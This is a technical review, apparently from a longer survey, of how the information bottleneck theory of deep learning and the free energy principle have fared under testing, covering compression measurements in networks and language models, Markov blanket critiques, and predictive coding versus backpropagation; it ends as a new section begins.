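When a tanh unit's input varies continuously, the information its output carries about the input has no upper limit. One way to measure this information is to sort the outputs into narrow bins and calculate how much information the bin gives about the input. Halving every bin creates two roughly equally likely parts, which raises the result by about one bit, and the halving can go on forever. Adding a little random noise to the output instead gives a finite value, but halving the noise also raises that value by about one bit.

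Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the same holds for whole layers, at almost every setting of the weights, if the activation function rises smoothly everywhere, like tanh. The theorem also covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. Ordinary ReLU can be an exception because it discards information by setting all negative sums to zero. With a finite dataset, the information changes only when two inputs that produced different activity start to produce the same activity, or the reverse. Small changes to the weights almost never cause this, so the information stays constant for long stretches of training or all of it.

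Amjad and Geiger had another objection, which would apply even if the mutual information were finite and known exactly. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of a layer's activity. Suppose one network's output is below 0.5 for every cat and above 0.5 for every dog, while another's puts cats and dogs in alternating bands. The two outputs can carry the same information about the picture and the label, but a single threshold separates the classes only in the first network. A good bottleneck score therefore doesn't guarantee that a representation is easy to use or that it will withstand small disturbances of the input.

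### Attempts to measure compression properly

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to the single range of bins that Saxe and colleagues had used for their ReLU network. The largest output can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so the activity of a layer with small outputs may fall almost entirely into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues chose new bins for every layer at every epoch, with the same number of distinct output values in each bin. For each activation function, they then trained 50 networks from different starting weights on the original twelve-digit task.

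Some of the ReLU networks compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and in others the information in the hidden layers hardly changed. Averaged over all 50 networks, the information was nearly flat. ELU and Swish, two other activation functions with no upper limit, produced compression on average, so a network can compress without a function that flattens at both ends. Weight decay made the ReLU networks compress strongly and kept them from overfitting.

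Across networks, however, compression in the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with test accuracy. Only compression in the output layer, which produces the network's answer, did. When a network answers yes-or-no questions confidently, its outputs are close to one of two values, so they carry about one bit. The correlation may therefore mean little more than that the confident networks were also the accurate ones.

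Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, built the noise into the network. Each hidden unit added a small random amount to its output, during and after training, and passed the result to the next layer. The information is then finite and is a property of the network rather than of the analysis. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected a network for MNIST digits, which made 51 validation errors compared with about 50 without noise, but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised the count to 2,200.

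"Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks" uses a single tanh unit to show that the output's information about the input falls when training clusters inputs of the same class. The inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the unit has to separate 3 from the rest. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and if the inputs are equally likely and the noise added to the output is small, the output can carry up to two bits. Further training pushes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 together at the flat end of tanh. The information drops to 1.5 bits when the noise makes two of these outputs indistinguishable, and to 0.81 bits when it makes all three indistinguishable.

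The same thing happened in a noisy version of the original network, where each layer's information rose as its representations spread out and fell as they clustered. Goldfeld and colleagues then tested the explanation by preventing the clustering with a weight penalty that kept most units away from the flat ends of tanh. The compression almost disappeared. The penalized network reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the unpenalized one, whose test loss rose while its later layers were compressing.

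The binned values that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 also track clustering, so they reflected a real effect, but not a loss of information. Shwartz-Ziv later cited the clustering result as clarifying what compression means geometrically. However, the measurement scales poorly. In the MNIST network without noise, even two bins per unit gave nearly the maximum value in every layer throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore had to examine individual units and the distances between representations, which showed representations of the same digit drawing closer together in the later layers.

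Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by training networks that rounded every unit's output to one of 256 levels before passing it on, which let them count a layer's states exactly. The network itself computes with the rounded values, so the rounding is not just another choice of bins for the measurement. In 50 runs on the original task, the output layer fitted and then compressed in both the tanh and ReLU networks. The only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network. Rounding to 16 levels gave plots more like those of 2017, but the networks then fitted the data less well, which suggests that the original bins had discarded detail the network needed.

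Lorenzen and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with a two-unit hidden layer on MNIST. It compressed slightly and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks passed 95% but lost hardly any information before their output layers, and their information planes showed nothing of interest. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) studies larger networks by first reducing the input and each noisy layer to four numbers. It reports no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary from layer to layer.

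### An objective, a bound and a description

An engineer can train a network to compress whether or not ordinary networks do so by themselves. In the variational information bottleneck, a method introduced by Alemi and colleagues in 2017, the network turns each input *x* into a probability distribution p(*t* | *x*), draws a summary *t* from it at random, and gives the label *y* a probability q(*y* | *t*). Training minimises the average of

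−ln q(*y* | *t*) + γ D[p(*t* | *x*) ‖ r(*t*)],

where r is a reference distribution, often a bell curve, and γ is the price of retained information. Averaged over the inputs, the divergence D equals I(X; T) plus the divergence between the overall distribution of *t* and r. The latter is never negative, so the penalty is always at least as large as the information the summary retains.

Several networks trained with objectives of this kind classify very well. Amjad and Geiger attribute this to their designers' departures from the bottleneck principle: they added noise, replaced the information with a bound, or included the rule that turns an output into a decision. *Aggregated Learning* (2020) likewise notes that solving the original problem yields only a representation, which still needs a classifier built on top, whereas a variational approximation may supply the classifier directly. These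 successes are evidence for a training method, but they can't show that SGD compresses when the objective doesn't reward compression.

The claim about generalisation still holds as a bound. In 2023, Kawaguchi and colleagues formally related a layer's information about the input to generalisation error. Like the bound that Tishby and Zaslavsky used, theirs is an upper bound, so it guarantees nothing about layers that retain a lot of information, and ReLU networks that generalise without compressing are consistent with it. But the information is still infinite in a deterministic tanh network, so a bound that grows with it places no limit on the error. Adding noise makes the bound finite, but it then applies to the noisy network rather than the original one.

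Most recent work uses the framework to describe what happens during training, and here the meaning of "compression" has changed most.

### New definitions of information

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, redefine the cost term around synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. For *N* input features the new cost is proportional to

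(1/2*N*) Σ [I(X*ᵢ*; Q) + I(X₋*ᵢ*; Q)],

where X*ᵢ* is one feature, X₋*ᵢ* is all the others together, and Q is based on the network's output, with extra weight on outputs that go with the correct label. Take two random bits as the input, and let Q equal the output. If the output copies the first bit, the cost is half a bit. If the output says whether the two bits differ, neither bit alone reveals anything about it, and the cost is zero. The original term, I(X; T), would be one bit for both outputs.

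Plotted this way, training shows compression for all five activation functions that Westphal and colleagues tried, while the standard measure showed it only for tanh. They report similar results for deep image networks. But "compression" has a different meaning here, because the new cost relates inputs to outputs and does not refer to hidden layers. It can therefore fall even if no layer discards anything.

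Westphal and colleagues prove that, for a network that predicts perfectly, the original objective is never greater than the new one. In that case, however, the output, Q and the label are all the same variable, so the new objective depends only on the data. Two networks that fit a training set perfectly get the same score on it even if only one of them generalises. Their argument that synergy helps generalisation also depends on the assumption that low information between input and output helps, for which they cite the 2017 experiment among other works. Their most useful evidence is separate from the redefined plots. Across image networks of 20 to 110 layers, those whose predictions depended more on the interaction between an image and its random cropping or flipping had smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of −0.79.

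Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power and counts every detail that observer could recover. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, drop that assumption. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm have a short description, so by the standard measures the trained network contains almost no information, even though it contains a great deal for an observer with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues look for the shortest description of a dataset that such an observer could use. This description consists of a model and whatever the model fails to predict, and they call the size of the model epiplexity.

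The area between the training loss curve and its final level is a rough measure of epiplexity. Random characters give almost no area because the loss never falls far. A simple repeated pattern also gives almost none because the loss falls at once. Data with structure that takes a long time to learn give a large area. Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity tracked performance on tasks unlike the training data, but they do not treat it as a guarantee. Their theory does not use the bottleneck's name and tests none of the three claims of 2017, because it concerns which data are worth training on.

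### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, come closest to repeating the 2017 experiment on a large scale. They used snapshots of the OLMo2 language models from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For 10,000 samples of web text, they applied a soft form of binning. They scaled each activity vector to length one and assigned it partly to each of 100 random directions, according to how closely it pointed that way. They then used these assignments to calculate how much information a model's activity, averaged over layers, contains about the current token (a word or part of a word) and about what follows.

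The OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters went through both phases. Information about the coming text rose, and information about the input later fell. In the 7-billion model, the switch between phases came as the loss began to level off. These results were a real test of the phase claim, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had stated it years before the models existed. The claim did not hold for every model. The 1-billion model expanded, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the supposed optimum. In Pythia, an older model family, the 1.4-billion model compressed, but the 6.9-billion model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a small model can't compress a very large dataset, and that the larger Pythia model had seen too little text, about 7.5% as much as the 1-billion OLMo2 model. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing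 the results.

The measured values still depend on the 100 directions and on a setting that controls how sharply vectors are assigned to them. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that they are only comparing models on the same data, not estimating the true entropy. They also use "optimal" loosely, for any model that retains as much information about the coming text as about the input, so a model that retained very little of either could qualify. For sequences of three or four tokens, information about the coming text fell along with information about the input, whereas in the original theory, networks keep the relevant information.

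Across 47 finished models, closeness to this optimum correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, but at only 0.07 with scores on the one that tests instruction-following. A comparison of finished models can't show whether compression during training improved any of them. Pretraining is also a poor test of the old claim about generalisation, because a model that mostly sees new text has little gap between training and test loss for compression to reduce.

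In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a model's activity varies substantially. The effective rank is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one. After a brief collapse at the start of training, the effective rank grew two- to threefold and then shrank. Li and colleagues report this pattern in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, including two that did not compress by the other measure.

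| Model | Information about the input after expansion (Conklin and colleagues) | Effective rank after expansion (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion | no lasting compression | shrinks |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | falls | shrinks |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | falls | not measured |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | falls | shrinks |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | still rising | shrinks |

The two groups were measuring different things. Stretching a model's activity in some directions and shrinking it in others changes the effective rank but not the exact mutual information, because the change is reversible. A lower rank also doesn't mean that the model has stopped using the weaker directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%. Removing only those ten made almost no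 difference. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that language models discard much: their layers add their results to their input instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve information.

Li and colleagues also offer a mechanism, based on a simple linear model trained by gradient descent. The model reproduced the phases when some classes were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. It first separates the common classes. When it later has to fit the rare ones into the same few dimensions, it reuses directions that are already strong. The later contraction disappeared when the classes were equally common or there were enough dimensions. Li and colleagues call the shortage of dimensions an "information bottleneck", but they do not mean Tishby's trade-off. Their mechanism also does not need the random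 wandering that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed.

### When a narrower claim is progress

Narrowing a claim is a normal response to evidence against it, and Goldfeld and colleagues show how it can be useful. They replaced "networks discard information" with "representations of the same class cluster". Their explanation of compression would have been wrong if the compression had continued after they suppressed the clustering. They also gave other researchers a measure that works in networks without noise, the distances between representations.

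The generalised bottleneck has not yet passed a comparable test, and until it does, the redefinition mainly keeps the theory's name in use. Researchers who are free to redefine information can probably find some quantity that falls during training, so the return of the compression phase is weak evidence for the new definition. Stronger evidence would come from comparing two networks that fit the training data equally well and showing that the synergy measure, calculated beforehand, predicts which one will do better on new data.

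The question is still open for language models, and it can be settled without new definitions. If Conklin and colleagues are right about the exceptions, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model should begin to compress when trained on more text, and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model should compress when trained on much less. If both happened with the estimator unchanged, the exceptions would support a more precise claim about model size and data. If neither happened, the appeal to size and data would only be a way to excuse the phase claim's failures.

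Simon and colleagues think some account of learning as compression will probably hold, but they say it must still explain how architecture and training produce the compression. The linear model of Li and colleagues is a first step towards such an explanation, and it uses neither mutual information nor the bottleneck trade-off.

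## The free energy principle: the theorem and what follows from it

The information bottleneck led to testable claims about networks, some of which turned out to be false. The free energy principle is much broader, and it is harder to say what would count against it. It began in 2006 as a theory of the brain, when the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues started from the fact that organisms survive only in a narrow range of states, as a fish survives only in water. A brain cannot calculate how improbable its current state is, but it could keep its variational free energy low, which is an upper bound on the state's *surprisal*, or negative log probability. From 2013, Friston turned this idea into a theorem about anything that persists and has a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates its inside from its outside.

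*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) says that one can model any such thing "as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory perturbations" and acting to stay in its characteristic states. The "as if" matters because the theorem does not require the thing to contain any machinery for inference.

### From random motion to inference

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, set out the derivation and the assumptions behind each step. It starts with random dynamics. Let *x* stand for all the variables inside and outside the system, and suppose that

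d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + ω,

where *f* gives the average direction of change and ω is random noise. The change may depend only on the present state. The noise must follow a bell curve, have constant strength, and be independent from one variable to the next and from one instant to the next.

The second step assumes a steady state, in which individual variables keep moving but the probability distribution over all of them, *p*\*(*x*), stays fixed. For example, if someone keeps stirring a cup of coffee after the cream has mixed in, the liquid circulates while the concentrations stay the same. The environment must be in a steady state too, which Millidge and colleagues think may assume away the real difficulty. A person's body stays stable on a flight around the world even though the surroundings change completely. The assumption is also awkward for a theory of learning, because training permanently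 changes a network's parameters, while the derivation describes a system that has already reached its steady state.

Given a steady state, one can rewrite the dynamics as

*f*(*x*) = (Γ − *Q*) ∇ ln *p*\*(*x*).

The gradient ∇ ln *p*\* points toward more probable states. The Γ part of the flow moves the system in that direction, which lowers its surprisal and offsets the spreading caused by the noise. The *Q* part, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, like the stirred coffee. This step needs a smooth *f*. The usual derivation also treats Γ and *Q* as constants, which is safe for linear systems but not in general.

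Next comes the blanket. Divide the variables into external states *e*, internal states *i* and blanket states *b*, and divide the blanket into sensory and active states. For a bacterium, these could be the surrounding fluid, the contents of the cell, the receptors in its membrane and the flagella that move it. The blanket condition is

*p*\*(*e*, *i* | *b*) = *p*\*(*e* | *b*) *p*\*(*i* | *b*).

Someone who knew the present state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The derivation then describes the internal and active states as flowing down the surprisal of the organism's own states, without reference to the environment. This works only if the solenoidal flow does not couple the groups. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, ruled out solenoidal coupling of internal or active states with external or sensory states.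 Millidge and colleagues find that the final result in its simple form requires a stronger condition, that no two groups are solenoidally coupled.

The last step interprets the internal states as performing inference. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, and the derivation assumes a smooth, invertible function σ that converts the first into the second. Suppose that when the blanket variable has the value *b*, the external variable is most likely to be *b* and the internal variable 2*b*. Then σ halves the internal value, so an internal value of 6 stands for an external value of 3. A theorist can then define a bell curve *q* over external states, centred on the converted value, and treat the internal state as encoding *q*. If *q* is close to the true posterior, variational free energy is close to surprisal, so a flow down one is approximately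 a flow down the other. The exact version also assumes that the most likely external state changes over time by the same rule as the external states, an assumption that researchers have heavily disputed.

The theorist chooses *q*, and the choice doesn't change the physics. Setting *q* equal to the true posterior makes free energy equal surprisal by definition, which Millidge and colleagues admit may look like "a mathematical sleight of hand". The derivation also treats the bacterium and its environment alike, so the same reasoning implies that the environment infers the state of the bacterium.

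### Two definitions of a blanket

The condition above is purely statistical, so the blanket need not be a physical barrier such as a cell membrane. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of a blanket in Friston's work. The 2013 paper required that internal and external states influence each other only through sensory and active states. Later papers used conditional independence, and the 2019 monograph claimed that the first property implies the second.

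Biehl and colleagues proved that neither implies the other. One of their counterexamples is a linear system with one variable of each kind. The internal and external variables never act on each other directly, but their steady-state matrix implies a correlation of about 0.15 between the two after accounting for the sensory and active variables, where a blanket requires zero. The correlation arises because perception and action form a loop, and disturbances travel around it. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the original intuition to networks without loops, where one can find a blanket by following the arrows, a rule that fails once there is a loop.

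The second target was the "free energy lemma" of 2013, which stated that a suitable *q* always exists and depends only on the internal states. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket but have no such *q*. Even when such a *q* exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the true posterior. Friston had argued that the divergence between the two has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum, which he took to be zero. But a slope of zero everywhere means only that the divergence is constant, and it need not be zero.

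Friston's newer papers avoid this result by letting *q* depend on the most likely internal state for the current blanket, as in the derivation above. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this different proposal. But they add that the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket, so it is unclear why anyone should attribute the beliefs to the inside. Once the blanket is known, the inside adds no information about the outside. That is strange for a brain, because someone in a windowless room can remember that it was raining a minute ago, although nothing now reaching their eyes or skin reveals it. If that memory carries information about the weather, the present state of the senses is not a blanket.

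### How many systems qualify

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, checked the conditions in linear systems with weak couplings, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. The blanket condition and the restrictions on solenoidal flow held only for a very narrow range of parameters. The systems that met these conditions lacked the asymmetry between perception and action typical of living things. Aguilera and colleagues expected nonlinear systems to do no better, but did not test any.

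Proponents have answered in two ways. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that something can have solenoidal coupling and still count as a system. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that an absence of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and show that whether there is one depends on the form of the solenoidal flow. They suggest that in systems spread out in space, short-range interactions may generally be enough for a blanket.

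Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. These blankets are "soft", meaning that they may leak. A "blanket index" measures the leak and tends to zero in large systems. This would solve the problem that blankets are scarce, but if nearly every large system has an approximate blanket, having one cannot explain what distinguishes a brain from a rock.

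In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the condition in a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. One of them forms spots that feed on the other, grow, divide, compete and die. All the interactions are short-range, so the spots should be good candidates for blankets. Pearson measured how much the concentration in a spot's core reveals about the concentration in a ring just outside it. Over 96,315 observations, the mutual information was 0.075 nats.

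If the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge were a blanket, taking it into account would have brought this figure close to zero. Instead, the figure rose to 0.130 nats, because the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, and knowing that difference lets us work out one concentration from the other. Using the concentrations at the edge instead of the flow lowered the figure only to 0.061 nats.

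Pearson then added a band of the surrounding chemicals to the blanket and measured the remaining dependence between the spot and whatever lay beyond the band. As a control, Pearson repeated the measurement on disks of the same size that contained no spot. In this table, a spot's radius is about 21 pixels, and values at or below zero are noise in the estimate.

| Remaining dependence (nats) | No band, flow alone | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
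|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

A band about one radius thick works as a blanket, which supports the claim that short-range interactions produce blankets. But the empty disks also have blankets, and thinner ones, so the condition does not distinguish the spots from the empty disks. This is a limited test of the theorem because the simulation contains no noise and Pearson compared averages over regions at single instants, not the full state of the system.

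### Average behaviour

The second objection from Aguilera and colleagues would apply even if every system had a perfect blanket. The derivation averages the rate of change over all the times the blanket is in a given state, then treats the result as the rate at which the average state changes. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 °C at many different moments, and the room is warming at some of them and cooling at others. The average rate of change may be zero, but telling whether the room is warming or cooling now requires the earlier readings, which the averaging discards. In the linear systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied, the free energy gradient was uninformative about how a particular system moved.

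Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already relaxed the claim in 2020, writing that the inference reading emerges "only in expectation". This avoids the mathematical error, but the result then describes an average over many possible histories rather than what any one organism does.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for identifying which variables in a statistical model a scientist may ignore. Friston uses them to mark the real boundaries of things. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and argue that the scientific standing of the first does not justify the second. Finding a convenient partition in a model does not show that the organism has a boundary there, let alone that the organism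 models what lies beyond it.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replied that the two kinds of Markov blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as 1 is the same number in the integers and the reals, although only the reals contain numbers between 1 and 2. He also recommended instrumentalism, which treats all scientific models as useful fictions and a blanket as part of the scientist's model of an organism. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts the distinction as helpful but treats the two readings as a continuum.

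Instrumentalism answers the charge of confusing a model with reality, but a useful fiction gives no reason to think that the organism itself infers anything. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston go further. They argue that anything coupled to its surroundings estimates statistics of those surroundings, and that estimating statistics is by definition a form of Bayesian inference. But they also describe one reading on which coupled things model each other in a "very trivial sense". On that reading, calling a system a model of its environment adds little to saying that the two interact.

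A more practical reply is to look for blankets in data. Critics had pointed out that a flame or an organism keeps replacing its matter, so no fixed set of particles can be its boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that labels each small component of a system as inside, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time. The algorithm looks for the division that gives the simplest account of the motion. The paper reports sensible labels for Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaotic motion.

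Beck and Ramstead define blankets over whole histories. If inside and outside never act on each other directly and their noise is independent, then anyone who knows the boundary's complete path can treat them as two separate systems driven by the same known force. Independence then follows from the lack of direct influence, as Friston originally supposed. Memory is no longer a problem, because the boundary's past includes the sight of the rain. But Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that such dynamics do not generally produce the steady-state blanket that the derivation above requires. They also say that a blanket indicates only a possible way to divide a system in two. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency that uses the same tools, also denies that having a blanket makes a system alive or an agent.

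### The charge of tautology

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain and AI safety, argues that the free energy principle would be of little use even if every step of its derivation were repaired. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) calls it an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that Friston and other proponents accept this. Whatever follows from the principle also follows from its premises, which Byrnes summarises as a thing that regulates itself and keeps its body intact. A biologist can therefore reach any of its conclusions without mentioning free energy. For the same reason, a claim that the principle implies that organisms do X is wrong if a simple model satisfies the premises without doing X.

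Byrnes recognises that every theorem is a tautology, so being one doesn't make the principle useless. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities, is also a tautology in this sense. But a physicist who tries to prove from scratch that a molecule drifting in empty space keeps its angular momentum will end up reproducing most of Noether's proof. Byrnes has seen no claim about the brain's algorithms for which the free energy principle is similarly hard to avoid.

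In the language of the principle, a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and switches on the heater to make the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring sticks, if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts, or if the heater can start only once an hour. An engineer who thinks in terms of feedback can answer easily, and Byrnes bets that someone reasoning about predictions would struggle. Nobody has tested this, so the example is an illustration and not evidence. It does show a drawback of the vocabulary, which uses the same word for what a thermostat does and for what a weather-forecasting computer does when it calculates future temperatures. Byrnes does not object to the narrower hypothesis that the human cortex performs approximate Bayesian inference, because that hypothesis is falsifiable.

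*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) accepts that the principle is a mathematical tool and defends its usefulness. It argues that control theory works well for devices that engineers design, but gives a less complete picture of brains and large neural networks, which grow or are trained. It also argues that a general framework provides a common language for agents whose design nobody knows in advance. The paper's main example is DishBrain, a culture of neurons connected to a video game.

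The reply also concedes that active inference is inspired by the free energy principle, not derived from it. Active inference is the theory that agents choose actions by minimising a related quantity, expected free energy, and most applications of the principle to behaviour use it. Millidge and colleagues hold the same view of the practical theories associated with the principle, saying that these theories don't depend on the principle being true and don't provide evidence for it. If so, a successful experiment on active inference is evidence only for active inference, not for the free energy principle.

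### Least action, Noether's theorem and natural selection

Defenders of the free energy principle often compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which is not considered empty. According to that principle, a physical system follows a path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, usually a minimum. Millidge and colleagues agree that the free energy principle cannot be falsified, but think the comparison is too generous. The step from an action to equations of motion is proved mathematically, but the principle of least action also makes the empirical claim that real systems have dynamics of this kind. Some possible dynamics are not of this kind, so the claim could have been false. Physicists can also write down a new action and derive the motion from it, whereas a theorist using the free energy principle must know a system's dynamics before identifying the free energy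 that the system appears to minimise.

Millidge and colleagues consider Noether's theorem a closer match, because it too states a correspondence between two kinds of mathematical object. It pairs symmetries with conservation laws, while the free energy principle pairs the flow of a system that has a steady state and a blanket with the flow of a Bayesian inference procedure. This pairing runs in one direction only, since nobody has shown that a system performing inference must have that statistical structure. Noether's theorem is useful because a symmetry is often easy to spot, and the conserved quantity then simplifies a hard calculation. They see only early signs that the free energy principle offers anything comparable.

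Natural selection is a useful comparison for the version that holds only on average. Evolutionary theory also describes averages over populations and doesn't determine what happens to each individual, yet it is among the most fruitful theories in science. Aguilera and colleagues use the same comparison as a criticism, because knowing that a population maximises fitness on average reveals little about what one animal will do next. A biologist can also count a real population, measure how strongly a trait is inherited and how much it affects survival, and predict the next generation's average, whereas the free energy average is over what Millidge and colleagues call a "counterfactual ensemble of possible systems", which nobody can count.

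### What an unfalsifiable principle can contribute

Although nobody can refute the theorem, researchers can check whether a given system meets its conditions. Millidge and colleagues call this the question of applicability, and doubt that brains strictly meet them. Organisms age and die, so they are never in a true steady state, and X-rays reach neurons without passing through the senses. The theorem could still hold approximately over short periods, but nobody has established how much of it holds when its conditions are only approximately met.

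The mathematics also lets a designer choose a steady state and work backwards to dynamics that reach it. Statisticians already do something similar when they sample from a complicated distribution, and adding solenoidal flow may help their methods converge faster, just as stirring mixes cream into coffee. The mathematics may also lead to algorithms that detect Markov blankets. Both applications can fail, since a sampler may be slow and a detection algorithm may draw boundaries in the wrong places.

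The principle cannot, however, provide evidence that a particular system performs inference. Pearson calculated a variational free energy for the chemical spots, treating each spot's core as encoding a belief about its surroundings. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose as a spot approached division, fell when the spot split and then rose again, as one might hope to see in a living thing. But a simple measure of how far the spot's profile differed from the average profile followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.934, and the spots obey two short equations that contain no beliefs. As Pearson argues, a good fit is evidence of inference only if the fit could have failed. A neuroscientist who wants to claim that the brain performs inference has to specify which model of the world it uses and which neurons encode that model.

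## The free energy principle in testable form

To test the free energy principle on a brain or a machine, researchers must first add bridging assumptions, such as a model of the world for the system to use or a rule for choosing actions. The predictions come from these assumptions, so a successful experiment primarily supports them. It also lends the principle some support if researchers would not have found the assumptions without the principle, or if rival approaches predicted a different result.

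### Predictive coding in a two-layer network

Predictive coding is the hypothesis that each level of the brain predicts activity at a neighbouring level and learns from the errors. The classic predictive coding model of vision dates from 1999, and the derivation of its error terms from a free energy dates from 2003. Both came before Friston and colleagues stated the general principle in 2006, so predictive coding is not one of the principle's predictions.

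The version that researchers compare with ordinary networks learns from labelled examples. Take an input *x*, a hidden layer with activity *h* and a target output *y*. The weights W₁ predict the hidden activity from the input, and W₂ predict the output from the hidden activity. If the units simply pass on their weighted sums, the two prediction errors are

ε₁ = *h* − W₁*x* and ε₂ = *y* − W₂*h*,

and the network minimises F = ½‖ε₁‖² + ½‖ε₂‖². Apart from constants, F is the variational free energy of a model in which every layer varies around its prediction in a bell curve of fixed width, and in which the approximate posterior puts all its weight on one value of *h*. The input and target stay fixed while the hidden activity settles, by repeated small steps in the direction

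Δ*h* = −ε₁ + W₂ᵀε₂.

Then the weights change, at a learning rate α:

ΔW₁ = α ε₁*x*ᵀ and ΔW₂ = α ε₂*h*ᵀ.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* gives the general form, which also includes the slope of the activation function. Each weight change depends only on the activity at one end of a connection and the error at the other, which is roughly the information available at a synapse. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the changes for SGD, instead passes the output error back through every layer, and many neuroscientists doubt the brain could do this.

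The two methods generally give different results. Suppose each layer has one unit, both weights are 1, the input is 1 and the target is 3. The network outputs 1, so its error is 2. The table shows the weight changes for a learning rate of 1.

| Method | Hidden activity | Change in W₁ | Change in W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive coding | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Predictive coding with fixed predictions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
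| Predictive coding with a 1% nudge, rescaled | 1.02 | 1.96 | 2.00 |

In ordinary predictive coding, the hidden unit settles at 2, halfway between the 1 predicted from the input and the 3 needed to match the target. This divides the error equally between the layers. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) showed that such a network can still approximate backpropagation. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) extended the result to other architectures by holding every prediction at the value it had before the target arrived. The hidden error then settles at exactly the value backpropagation would give, as in the third row.

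Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, proved that with fixed predictions and a step size of 1, a network of L layers reaches the exact values in L steps. But in that case the procedure is backpropagation with extra steps that only compute zeros, so Rosenbaum questions whether it is any more biologically plausible than backpropagation.

The last row replaces the fixed target with a weak pull towards it, and divides the resulting changes by the strength of the pull. The weaker the pull, the closer the result comes to backpropagation. A fourth route, which needs neither change, is to use networks that are much wider than they are deep. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) shows that the two methods converge in such networks with suitable scaling.

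These results suggest how a brain might learn as effectively as an artificial network. They also make predictive coding harder to confirm, because a network that makes the same weight changes as backpropagation will perform equally well whether or not anyone describes it as minimising free energy. Evidence for predictive coding in particular has to come from cases where the two methods differ.

### How predictive coding networks perform

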